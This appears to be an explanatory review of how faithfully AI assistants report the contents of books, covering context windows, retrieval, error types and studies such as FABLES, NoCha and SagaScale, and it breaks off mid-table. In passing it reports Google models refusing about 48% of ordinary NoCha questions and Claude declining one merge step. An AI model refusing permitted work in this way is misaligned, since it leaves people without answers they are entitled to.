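# How Faithfully AI Assistants Represent the Books They Answer Questions About

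## What counts as a faithful answer about a book

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what an author argues, how a plot turns out or where a line comes from. Each assistant uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text, one small piece at a time. Some readers attach the book as a file, while others type only its title. Amazon has built its own assistant, Ask this Book, into its Kindle app. Many of the people asking will never open the book, so what they believe about it depends on whether the answer agrees with what the author wrote.

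Faithfulness is the agreement between an answer and the source text it is meant to report. It is narrower than correctness, and it depends a good deal on how much of the book the model had available when it answered.

### Tokens and context windows

Models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about three quarters of a word, though the count for the same text varies by model. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) gathered 67 novels, all but four of them from 2023 and 2024. The novels averaged 98,587 words, or 127,324 tokens, and ranged from about 49,000 to 336,000 tokens. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, put *War and Peace* at roughly 753,000 tokens.

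The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can handle at once. It has to hold the book, the question, any earlier conversation and the answer. *Context windows*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares it to a working memory, separate from the text the model was trained on. The largest windows now hold most books with room to spare. Current Claude models have windows of 1 million tokens, and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

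The context window available in an app may be much smaller. Paid Claude subscribers get between 200,000 and 1 million tokens, depending on the model, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. In May 2026, Google listed 32,000 tokens for Gemini app users without a paid plan, 128,000 on its AI Plus plan and 1 million on higher plans. The average novel in the 67-book sample is about four times as long as the free window allows. It would fit in the 128,000-token window, with fewer than 700 tokens left for the question and the answer. Google warns that when a file exceeds the window, answers may ignore part of it or miss connections across it.

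A successful upload also doesn't prove that the model has read the whole file. ChatGPT accepts text files of up to 2 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, and that limit is nearly twice the context window of GPT-6 Astra.

### How an assistant arrives at an answer

When a reader types only a title, the model may answer from what it learned about the book in training, without the text. In *NovelQA* (2024), the older model GPT-4 answered 61% of multiple-choice questions about well-known novels correctly without seeing the novels, but only 34% when it had to write the answer out. This may not hold for little-known books, since *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) shows that the amount of memorised text varies widely between books. What a model remembers about a classic also comes partly from other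 people's writing about it because, as Karpinska and colleagues point out, the training data probably include articles and summaries as well as the novel. An answer from memory can therefore repeat a critic's version of the book, and the model has no text to check it against.

Retrieval supplies some of the text. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes the usual steps, which for a book run like this:

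1. Software cuts the book into chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens.
2. A second model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the results.
3. When a question arrives, the system looks for the chunks closest to it in meaning, often with a keyword search alongside to catch exact names and phrases.
4. The best matches go into the context window with the question, and the model writes its answer from those.

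The search can miss the passage that matters. In Anthropic's tests, on material that included fiction, 5.7% of the relevant passages were missing from the top 20 chunks, and a set of improvements reduced that to 1.9%. A chunk can also lack the surrounding sentences needed to understand it. Anthropic's example is a line from a company filing, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which identifies neither the company nor the quarter. Similarly, an author may spend three pages explaining a view in order to refute it, and a chunk from the middle of those pages looks just like the author's own opinion.

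Some questions can't be answered from a few passages. Karpinska and colleagues asked annotators how much text a checker would need to verify 121 pairs of true and false claims about eight of the books in their study. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs. For 47.9%, the checker would have to reason over the whole book.

In agentic retrieval, the model runs several searches of its own before answering. *ITER* (2026) recounts that early systems searched once per question, while later ones let the model examine the results and search again. This helps when a retrieved passage doesn't show who is speaking, because the model can search for the speaker. But it has to recognize that something may be missing. If the first search returns a plausible passage, the model may stop there and miss a retraction forty pages later.

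Whole-text reading puts the entire book in the context window before the question. No page is missing, but models do not use every part of a long input equally well. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models performed better on material near the beginning and end of the input than on material in the middle, and Anthropic still warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. Published findings conflict on whether whole-text reading or retrieval gives better answers. Whole-text reading also costs more. Belcak and colleagues calculated that three freely downloadable models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000, so a company has a reason to search a book even when all of it would fit in the window.

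Developers have summarised books longer than the context window in stages. *BooookScore* (2023) describes two ways to do this. In one, the model summarises each chunk separately, then merges neighbouring summaries until only one remains. In the other, it keeps a running summary, revising it after each chunk and compressing it when it grows too long. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the example size in *BookAsSumQA* (2025), the average novel has 63 chunks. A detail that looks minor in chunk 5 but decides the plot in chunk 60 may be dropped from the summary before its importance is clear, and neither method includes a step that goes back to look for it.

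Commercial products mix these methods. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, as it stood in June 2026, explains that the assistant took in the first 110,000 tokens of a single long document and used search for the rest. For the average novel, this means the assistant could reach the last 17,000 tokens, including the ending, only through search. The guide also says this approach can struggle to summarise very large documents. Anthropic says that Claude's "projects", where a user stores files for repeated questions, switch to retrieval automatically when the files approach the limit of the context window. A reader may therefore get whole-text reading of a short book and retrieval from a long one without having asked for either.

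### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the source says. When a book contains a mistake, a factual answer can therefore be unfaithful. Suppose a history of London dates the Great Fire to 1665, and a reader asks what date the book gives. The faithful answer is 1665, although the fire broke out in 1666. An assistant that replies "The book dates the fire to 1666" gives the correct year for the fire but misreports the book. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of errors in machine-written summaries, gives a starker example: if a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" counts as an error in the summary, even though it is true. The most useful reply about the fire would give the book's date and separately note that it is wrong.

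What a model learned in training can lead it to misrepresent a book even when it has the text. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may contradict, ignore or distort supplied text that conflicts with its training, while still writing fluently. In a mild case, the model corrects a date without saying so. An author with an unorthodox thesis is probably at more risk, since the model will mostly have learned the orthodox one.

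True additions are harder to judge. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One summary placed a London mayoral election in 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article. They were willing to accept such additions when accurate, but noted that researchers had reached no consensus on whether to do so. More than 90% of the additions in their sample were wrong. That figure comes from 2020 systems summarizing short news articles, so it can't be applied to a present-day assistant answering questions about a book. For questions about what is in a book, the strict rule seems better because the person is asking about that book. Under this rule, an addition from outside the book is an error unless the answer marks it as coming from outside.

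### Five kinds of error in one passage

Here is an invented passage from an invented book about town planning, by an equally invented author, Ruth Calder.

> When Harwick closed its market street to cars, the shopkeepers expected to be ruined. "Trade follows the car," their spokesman, Tom Ellery, told the council. But they were not ruined, and over the next two years the street's takings rose by a tenth. I would not give the closure all the credit, since a new railway station opened that same spring.

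A reader asks whether Calder thinks the closure helped the shops. A faithful answer would be: "Calder thinks it did, in part. Takings rose by a tenth, but Calder attributes some of the rise to a new railway station." The following answers are each unfaithful in a different way.

- Fabrication is content in the answer that the source does not contain. "In part. Takings rose by a tenth and shoppers told a survey that they liked the change, but Calder gives some of the credit to a new railway station." There is no survey in the passage.
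- Contradiction is a statement that the source rules out. "In part. Takings rose by a third, but Calder gives some of the credit to a new railway station." The figure was a tenth.
- Misattribution assigns a statement, view or quotation to the wrong person, work or passage. "No. Calder believes that trade follows the car." That was Ellery's opinion, and Calder quotes it in order to dispute it.
- Overstatement makes a claim stronger, broader or more certain than the author made it. "Yes. Calder shows that closing the street raised takings by a tenth." Calder expressly declined to go that far.
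- Omission leaves out something the source treats as important, so that the answer misleads though each sentence is true. "Takings rose by a tenth in the two years after the closure." So they did, and without the railway station the reader will conclude that the closure was the reason.

These categories overlap a little. "A third" is also absent from the passage, so one could call it a fabrication, but the word is more useful for matters the text doesn't cover. Attribution drift, a similar error to misattribution, states as fact a view that the source assigns to someone. A reader given "No, because trade follows the car" cannot tell that this was a shopkeeper's prediction, or that it proved wrong. Many research papers group such errors as hallucinations and use a coarser division from Maynez and colleagues. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse information that is in the source (Ellery's opinion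 under Calder's name), and extrinsic ones add information that is not (the survey).

Omissions are hard to detect. Researchers often split an answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that make sense on their own, and compare each with the text. The survey fails that test, but the answer that leaves out the station passes because its only claim is true. To catch the omission, a checker has to know what else belonged in the answer, which requires knowing the whole book when the answer is about the whole book.

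Sometimes the faithful response is to give no answer. If the reader asks what the closure cost the council, the assistant should say that the answer is not in the passage. Both this and declining to answer at all are called abstention.

### When the text allows more than one reading

Readers will disagree about whether Calder is a campaigner for car-free streets. One will think so because of that last sentence, while another will object that Calder claims only that the closure did no harm. Both can cite the text, and "not all the credit" could mean that the closure deserves most of the credit or very little.

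The governess who tells most of Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* reports seeing two ghosts, and critics have long argued over whether they are real or she imagines them. The story supports either view, so checking the text won't establish one right answer. Many readings are still wrong, such as one in which the boy Miles survives, since he dies at the end. An assistant can answer faithfully by presenting a reading as an interpretation and citing the passages that support it, or by reporting that readers disagree. It overstates the case if it presents it as settled that the ghosts are imaginary.

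Tests tend to avoid questions about what a book means, because a test needs an answer key. Karpinska and colleagues had new readers of six of the books in their test label 152 claims as true or false, and the new labels matched the originals on 148. Two of the researchers also went through every pair of claims to settle any that seemed subjective. Because the remaining claims concern what happens in a novel, a model's score on them is little evidence of how it handles questions about what the novel means.

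### The kinds of evidence

People who have just read a book can judge an assistant's claims about it and notice what is missing, but their time is expensive and the samples stay small. Question-and-answer tests on novels can compare many models at once, but they mostly cover plot and character, so they are weaker evidence of how faithfully assistants represent books that make an argument.

Controlled experiments change one thing, such as the length of the text, and hold the rest constant, which makes them the best evidence about causes. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, controls the documents themselves by generating leases and other texts from a database of made-up facts, so the right answers are known in advance. Models that were good at finding facts in these documents could still invent facts that were not there, so a test has to include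 questions the text does not answer. Roig treats success on these documents as necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones, and books resemble the generated leases even less than real leases do.

Checking quotations and page references against the source gives the clearest results, because they either match or they don't, but an accurate quotation can still support a false account of the argument. Audits of commercial assistants test the products people use, but only at one date and mostly on documents and news. Authors who complain about answers know their books better than any tester, but nobody counts the answers they had no reason to complain about. Studies of readers measure whether people notice a distorted account and what they believe after reading it.

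## Readers checking claims about books they have read

A reader who has just finished a novel can often judge a claim about it from memory. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read the books for enjoyment, which cost far less than paying people to read whole novels for the study. This was the first large human check of faithfulness in summaries of whole books. They generated the summaries in February 2024 with five models that have long been superseded, so the scores are poor evidence about a current assistant, but the procedure and the kinds of error remain more relevant.

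### From a book to a list of claims

The researchers recruited 14 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and bought 26 books that these people reported having read. All but two of the books came out in 2023 or early 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned much about them in training. The books are all fiction, mostly romance, fantasy and thrillers, except for David Grann's *The Wager*, a work of history. They averaged 121,467 tokens in length.

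Each model summarised every book by the merging method described earlier, but chunk sizes differed greatly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the freely downloadable Mixtral used chunks of 2,048 tokens, which split an average book into about 60 pieces. GPT-4 Turbo used chunks of 100,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus used chunks of 180,000, so these two often received the whole book at once. The finished summaries averaged 594 tokens, or about 450 words.

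GPT-4 then broke each summary into atomic claims. The researchers told it to replace pronouns with names and to include the relevant time, place and cause wherever possible. For example, Claude's summary of Rebecca Ross's fantasy romance *Divine Rivals* has a sentence in which "she" hasn't heard from "him" in months and becomes a war correspondent to find him. In the extracted claim, "she" is Iris Winnow and "him" is her brother Forest, so a reader can check it on its own. But the claim also drops the words "to find him", so the reader checking the claims would not have seen the motive if it had been wrong.

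Such losses seem to have been small. The researchers traced 100 randomly chosen claims back to their summaries and found nothing added or altered. In a separate check of 20 summaries, 3.8% of the sentences had no matching claim, and most of those were generic remarks about intrigue and danger.

The readers labeled each of the 3,158 claims faithful, unfaithful, partial support or can't verify. They explained their choices, quoted the book where they could, and commented on each summary as a whole. They had a searchable copy of the book open beside the claims. Readers earned $40 a summary, or $200 for the five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours.

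### The scores

In each row below, the first four percentages are shares of claims, and the last is the share of summaries that readers criticised for leaving out something important.

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 65% |
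| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 65% |

Claude's claim scores cover 24 of the 26 books. For the other two, one of the partial summaries was mainly about the material printed after the story, and Claude declined to merge it with a summary of the story.

Most of the claims outside the 91% rated faithful had partial support, and only about one claim in 50 overall was flatly unfaithful. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was one in nine.

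Claude's large chunks may not explain its lead, because GPT-4 did about as well from 60 small pieces as GPT-4 Turbo did from 100,000 tokens at a time. No model summarised the books at two different chunk sizes, so the study can't separate the effect of chunk size from the quality of the model.

### What the readers found wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject, leaving out 42 for which the reader's explanation was unclear.

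The largest group, 38.6%, concerned the state of a character or a relationship. In Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals*, Roman Kitt's father presses him to join the family business, but according to the reader, the father in the novel bribes people to get Roman his dream job. Another 31.5% concerned events. In one claim about R.F. Kuang's *Yellowface*, a dead writer's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, but no such confrontation takes place in the novel.

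Causes and effects made up 11.2%. One of these claims is right that a woman's ex-boyfriend becomes a murder suspect, but gives the wrong reason, that the killings are meticulous. In the book, he is a suspect because he abused her. General statements about the narrative, such as a claim that a largely linear story is full of flashbacks, made up another 11.2%. The remaining 7.5% concerned what characters think and feel.

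Half of the errors (50.2%) took indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one claim about Emma Cline's *The Guest* was that Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. The reader rejected it because they have none. Jack comes from a wealthy, privileged home, and what little the novel reveals of Alex's life is nothing like that. To see the mistake, a reader has to combine what the book reveals about both characters. A single passage was enough to refute another 36.8% of the errors, such as a claim about a "brief affair" between two people who are married in the book. Refuting the rest required a subjective judgment or information from outside the text.

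The researchers also recorded how each claim conflicted with the book. Readers said the book contradicted the claim, directly or indirectly, in about 80% of cases, and that nothing in the book supported it in 19%. Fabrication was therefore less common than contradiction among the claims readers called unfaithful, though some of the claims they couldn't verify may also have been fabricated. Someone who hasn't read the book has little reason to suspect an error that uses its real characters and events.

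Some fabrications came from acknowledgements, author biographies and other material before and after the story in the book files. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of one fantasy novel included four invented modern city-dwellers, among them an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator. The researchers traced these characters to a mention of the author's social media accounts at the end of the file. Such material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries from each model other than Claude. Removing it beforehand would prevent the problem, but a person who uploads an ebook is unlikely to think of that.

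### Omissions and the weight on endings

A 450-word summary has to leave out nearly all of a book, so the omissions that matter are those a reader of the book considered serious. Readers most often complained about missing events, which affected a third of Claude's summaries and about two thirds of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out an important character in 23% of their summaries. These figures are probably too low, because they come from general comments in which readers didn't have to list every omission.

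One reader of *Divine Rivals* objected that GPT-4 Turbo's summary left out the "huge plot point" that Roman and Carver are the same person. The summary describes Carver as a mysterious figure with whom Iris corresponds through enchanted typewriters, and Roman as her colleague and former rival. Each description could pass as true, but a person who relied on the summary would think Roman and Carver were two different men.

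The accuracy of a model's claims was only loosely related to the completeness of its summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had nearly the same share of faithful claims, but readers complained of omissions in 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims but did no worse than GPT-4 on omissions.

Readers also thought that at least 20% of Claude's summaries (only about five) and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's (about two) focused too much on the end of the book. One reader complained that Claude's summary "disproportionately addresses the epilogue". The researchers suspected a weakness in handling long inputs, because these were the two models that often received the whole book.

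Newer models' summaries also lean towards the end of the book. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 out-of-copyright novels with summaries of the same novels by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automatic system matched each sentence to the chapters it describes. On a scale from 0 at the start of the novel to 1 at the end, the average sentence was at 0.54 in the Wikipedia summaries and 0.57 in those by GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference in averages is small, but the extra weight is concentrated, and GPT 5.4's summaries have a visible spike in the last part of the book.

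Larger models emphasized endings more. Models also emphasized endings more when they had the full text than when they had only the title and author, so having the book made them less like the human writers in this respect. GPT 5.4 emphasized endings even though it skipped fewer chapters than the Wikipedia writers did (17% versus 22%).

The automatic matching was imperfect, scoring 80 out of 100 against human labels for four of the novels on a measure that counts both missed and false matches. A summary can also give the last chapter too much room and still be right about it. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) provides some evidence of a separate accuracy problem, finding that summaries were less faithful to the middle of long inputs.

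### How errors accumulate

A person who reads a summary takes in all of its claims, so the chance that every one of them is faithful matters as well as the average. If each claim is faithful with probability $p$, and the claims are independent of one another, then all $n$ of them are faithful with probability $p^n$. Claude's summaries had about 23 claims each. At 91% a claim,

$$0.91^{23} \approx 0.11,$$

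so about one summary in nine should be faithful throughout. An answer to a question is usually shorter. With five claims at the same rate, the chance would be 62%, though Kim and colleagues did not test answers and the rate could be quite different for them.

If only unfaithful claims count as failures, and partially supported ones do not, the failure rate is 2.1% per claim, and about 61% of summaries with 23 claims should have no failures.

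The readers rated only four of the 130 summaries faithful throughout (a footnote in the paper says five). Assuming independence, Claude would be expected to produce two or three such summaries, and the other four models about 0.2 in total. Instead, Claude produced none, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced two, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral produced one each.

Claude's lack of error-free summaries could easily be bad luck, since independent errors would give that result roughly one time in 15. The weaker models' four error-free summaries are much harder to explain by chance. Their errors must have clustered, so that a few summaries had none and others had many. In the worst summary, two thirds of the claims were wrong or only partly right.

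The clustering may have several causes. A model that confuses two characters will probably get every claim about them wrong, and some books are harder to follow than others. Some of the clustering may come from the readers, because a lenient reader would pass more of the claims about a book than a strict one. Vague summaries may also have contributed, since a general claim, such as that a war novel explores sacrifice and resilience, is unlikely to be wrong. Readers found 38.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries vague or generic.

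So $p^n$ is only a rough guide, and it can badly underestimate the number of clean summaries from a model that makes many errors. Clean summaries were still rare, at about 3% of the total.

People tend to be more forgiving when asked for a single verdict on a whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that they often call a summary faithful when one of its sentences is wrong. Their overall verdicts followed the average of the sentence labels more closely than the worst label, although under the strict definition a single bad sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Similarly, all 24 of Claude's summaries contained at least one claim that the reader hadn't accepted as faithful, but readers raised factual problems in their general comments on only 58% of them. A study that collects only overall verdicts will therefore tend to miss isolated errors, which is a good reason to check claims one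 at a time.

### How far to trust one reader

Most of the books had only one reader. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two books, and the readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Readers disagreed on the other ten or so claims, or 9%, the same as the share of Claude's claims that were not labeled faithful. The comparison is loose, because the 115 claims came from all the models' summaries and Claude's may have been easier to agree on. Even so, a study with one reader per book could hardly distinguish a model with 91% faithful claims from one with 95%, though it can distinguish 91% from 70%. Individual readers were consistent, giving a claim the same label in all 46 cases where it appeared in both the first and last summaries they checked.

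Some disagreements have no right answer. One reader rejected the claim that Forest is torn between protecting Iris and confronting his past actions, because he makes no "real effort" to confront them. Another reader could reasonably accept the claim. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) treats such cases separately, adding labels for ambiguous and subjective claims to an existing collection of short-story summaries. In *LongNovel* (2026), two annotators who disagreed about an error in a summary of a novel discussed it until they reached a joint verdict.

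Asking the author removes any doubt about whether the judge knows the text. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had writers assess summaries of their own short stories, which had not appeared online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 each made faithfulness mistakes in more than half of their summaries. These models are also long superseded, but the result shows that models can make such mistakes on texts shorter than a book. Authors know what they meant, though, so they may fault a summary for missing something that isn't in the story.

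The larger difficulty is applying these findings about summaries to questions about books. A model writing a summary can keep to the parts of the plot it knows well, but a question may concern a detail it would otherwise have left out, which could make answers less faithful than summaries. But an assistant that can search for the right passage has an advantage over one that has compressed the whole book in 60 steps. The sample also includes almost no books that make an argument, and none of the error categories covers confusing an author's opinion with an opponent's, a risk that seldom arises in plot summaries.

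### What newer models have changed

The best recent comparison of human and machine summaries of fiction comes from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on several kinds of material, including 300 samples from Chinese web novels. Three native speakers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing which editor or model had written it.

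In a subset of 24 novel samples, the editors' summaries scored 0.34 points higher on faithfulness than the models' average. The models might have seen the editors' published summaries in training, so the researchers paid people to write new summaries of the same samples without AI. With these, the gap widened slightly to 0.38 points. The models' summaries scored a little higher on coherence.

Having the models check their own work helped only a little. Across all the kinds of material, human summaries beat the models' on faithfulness in 68% of comparisons. When each model compared its draft with the source and revised it, the figure fell to 64%.

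The evidence on how many individual claims are wrong is weaker. Liu and colleagues used automatic checkers to test the claims in the novel summaries against the source text. The checkers found support for 77% to 79% of the models' claims and 84% of the editors'. The checkers probably reject many true claims, since editors are unlikely to get one claim in six wrong, and Kim and colleagues had already found that automatic checkers performed poorly on claims about novels. The gap of about six points between editors and models is more informative than either score. These scores can't be compared with Claude 3 Opus's 91%, which came from human readers.

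Unlike the earlier readers, the people who rated the web-novel summaries hadn't chosen to read the source beforehand, though they had it in front of them. They also scored whole summaries, which invites the forgiving judgments described above. None of these 2026 studies used readers who already knew a book to label a current model's claims about it one by one. The studies therefore show that models still fall short of careful human summarisers, but not how far models have improved on 91%.

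## Question-and-answer tests on whole novels

In a question-and-answer test, researchers choose the questions and correct answers in advance, so a model can't limit its responses to the parts of a book it handles well. The tests below use mostly fiction, which limits what they can show about books that make an argument.

### Two claims about one event

Karpinska and colleagues released their test, NoCha (short for "A Novel Challenge"), in June 2024. It consists of 1,001 pairs of claims about the 67 novels described earlier. Readers who already knew a book wrote a true claim about an event or character in it, then a false version that differed in one respect. A model drafted one of the two claims in about 30% of the pairs.

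One pair of claims on the NoCha website is about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. In the true claim, Nusis can't work out what type of portal a key from Rona's wooden chest opens, despite her skills, while in the false claim she succeeds. She fails because the "key" is really the cure for a poison, and a model that has understood this can judge both claims.

The model receives the whole book with one claim at a time, and it scores only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. This rule denies credit for some lucky correct answers. One model rejected the true claim about Nusis because, it wrongly stated, the key had not come from Rona's chest. It correctly rejected the false claim, which mentions the same chest, but did not object to that detail. Marking each claim separately would have given the model half the points even though it hadn't followed the plot.

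A model that guesses gets 25% of pairs right, since it has a one in two chance with each claim. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. None of the freely downloadable models reached 25%, which is possible because a model that answers "true" every time gets no pairs right. The scores cover somewhat different books, because some novels didn't fit in the smaller context windows and Google's models refused to answer in about 48% of cases. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models attempted, the top three stayed in the same order.

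The new readers mentioned earlier labeled 97.4% of single claims correctly, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. The scores above are for pairs, so they aren't directly comparable with this human score. If the readers' errors were independent, they would get both claims right in roughly 95% of pairs ($0.974^2 \approx 0.95$), compared with 56% for GPT-4o.

In the published counts, GPT-4o got both claims right in 344 of the 617 pairs it attempted and both wrong in only 15. In the other 258 (42%), it gave both claims the same verdict, although one was true and the other false. Its errors therefore rarely fit a consistent but mistaken account of the plot. It accepted 24% of the false claims, so a reader who misremembers a plot and asks an assistant to confirm it may be told they are right.

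The models did better on claims that depend on a single spot in the book. Across the six commercial models, Karpinska and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle, 47.6% on pairs that needed a longer passage, and 41.6% on pairs that needed the whole book. The first figure is imprecise because it rests on only about 15 pairs, but the downward trend is what one would expect.

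Accuracy also varied by genre, with the same models getting 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use general knowledge when a story is set in the real world, though readers may also have written harder claims about invented worlds. A work of philosophy that gives familiar words new meanings might cause similar trouble. NoCha can't show whether it does, because its only work of non-fiction is a collection of essays.

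### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

The models had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. Three of the researchers checked the explanations for 293 correct verdicts about seven books they had read, and found errors in 95 of the explanations, about a third. The rate ranged from 17% for Claude 3 Opus to 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and was 22% for GPT-4o.

One false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* described Owen as the cousin of another character, Trey. Owen is actually the cousin of Sonya, the main character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored a point for labeling the claim false, but its reason was wrong. It said Owen doesn't try to solve the book's mystery, although he does, and it repeated the error that he is Trey's cousin.

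A person who asks an assistant about a book often gets little besides the explanation. If 22% of all GPT-4o's correct verdicts came with unsound explanations, as in the checked sample, only about 60% of its responses would have combined a right verdict with a sound explanation ($0.77 \times 0.78$). The estimate is rough because the checked explanations came from a small part of the test. Still, accuracy on a test like this is best read as an upper limit on the share of responses that were faithful throughout.

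A wrong verdict is stronger evidence. The model had the entire book and was told to judge by it, and human readers almost always agreed on the answer, so a wrong verdict misreports the book. But an assistant might not have volunteered the same mistake. NoCha allows only "true" or "false", and some wrong verdicts were probably guesses that an assistant free to say "I'm not sure" could have avoided.

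*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap between answers and reasons with a more unusual task. The researchers had two models invent 795 episodes from the earlier lives of 40 characters in 13 books, and people who knew the books well labeled each episode as consistent with the book or not. In one episode, the Abbé Faria of *The Count of Monte Cristo* goes to Goa and secretly studies an ancient Indian medical text. No sentence in the novel rules this out, but the annotators rejected it because Faria never shows medical expertise in the story and doesn't speak Hindi. By the researchers' count, judging 88% of the episodes requires evidence from more than one part of the book.

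On 100 of the episodes, new human readers answered correctly 82% of the time and gave sound reasons 79% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from memory, averaged 68.7% correct answers, compared with 50% for guessing, and its reasons were sound in only 43% of cases. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web, answered correctly less often (63%) but gave sound reasons more often (51%).

Each model in this study had either no text or 40 retrieved passages, about 20,000 tokens in total, so the results concern memory and retrieval, not reading a whole book. The passages made most models better at spotting contradictions but also more likely to reject plausible episodes over minor or debatable points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with them than without. The human readers' own 82% suggests that the answer key involves judgment. The annotators disagreed, for instance, about whether a martial-arts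 master could plausibly be 120 years old.

### Why planted sentences were easier to find

When these tests appeared, developers were already reporting near-perfect scores on long texts. Most came from "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a researcher inserts an unrelated sentence into a long document and asks the model about it. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo found the sentence 100% of the time and Command R, a freely downloadable model, found it 98% of the time. On NoCha, they scored 40.2% and 19.6%.

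A planted sentence stands out because it makes sense on its own and is unrelated to the text around it. Evidence for a question about a novel is harder to pick out, since it resembles the surrounding text and may refer to a character only as "he". A sentence that seems to answer the question may also be false within the story. When GPT-4o judged a claim about Laura McHugh's thriller *Safe and Sound*, it cited as evidence a statement that is clearly a lie in the story. To avoid this mistake, a model has to use information about who is speaking and what that person wants, which may depend on something two hundred pages earlier.

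Models scored only 59.8% on the NoCha pairs that one or two sentences could settle, so the need to combine distant passages can't fully explain their errors. Even on these pairs, recognizing the right sentence took some understanding of the story.

Artificial tests can still be some guide to which model will do better on a novel. RULER, a harder set of these tests, includes several kinds of planted sentence and other made-up tasks. Five models have scores on both RULER and NoCha at around 128,000 tokens, and they rank in the same order on each when the main NoCha prompt is used. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first on both, with 94.4% on RULER and 48.1% on NoCha. As that gap shows, RULER scores were a very poor guide to how well the models would do on novels.

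### Searching a novel or reading all of it

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of retrieval with whole-text reading. Their test has 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens, about twice the length of those in NoCha.

A model wrote the questions from plot summaries on Wikipedia and the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike, together with matching passages from the books. Each question was supposed to need facts from more than one passage and to have a short answer. Another model then checked the answers on the web. To remove questions that models could answer from memory, Du and colleagues gave every question to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with only the novel's title, and dropped it if any of the four answered correctly. This step accounted for most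 of the questions removed from the initial 11,584. On the questions that remained, the best score without the book was 11.7%.

This filter tends to keep faulty questions, because no model is likely to match a wrong answer key. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found 95 fully correct, so the highest realistic score is about 95%. One of the paper's examples asks how Toad gets away after confessing to an engine driver, but lists the novel as *Oliver Twist* instead of *The Wind in the Willows*. The filter also leaves mostly details that models don't remember, so the scores shouldn't be applied to the best-known facts about a famous book.

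Each model answered the questions by reading the whole text and by using two kinds of retrieval. Simple retrieval gave it the three 512-token passages most similar to the question, while agentic retrieval let it run up to eight searches, each returning three passages. For each model, the table covers only questions about books that fit in its context window. The last five rows cover all 1,124 questions, but the models above them answered questions about the shorter books only, so their scores are best compared across a row. "Format errors" are whole-text answers that did not follow the required layout.

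| Model | Window (tokens) | Simple retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Whole text | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,000 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 63.6% | 0.6% |
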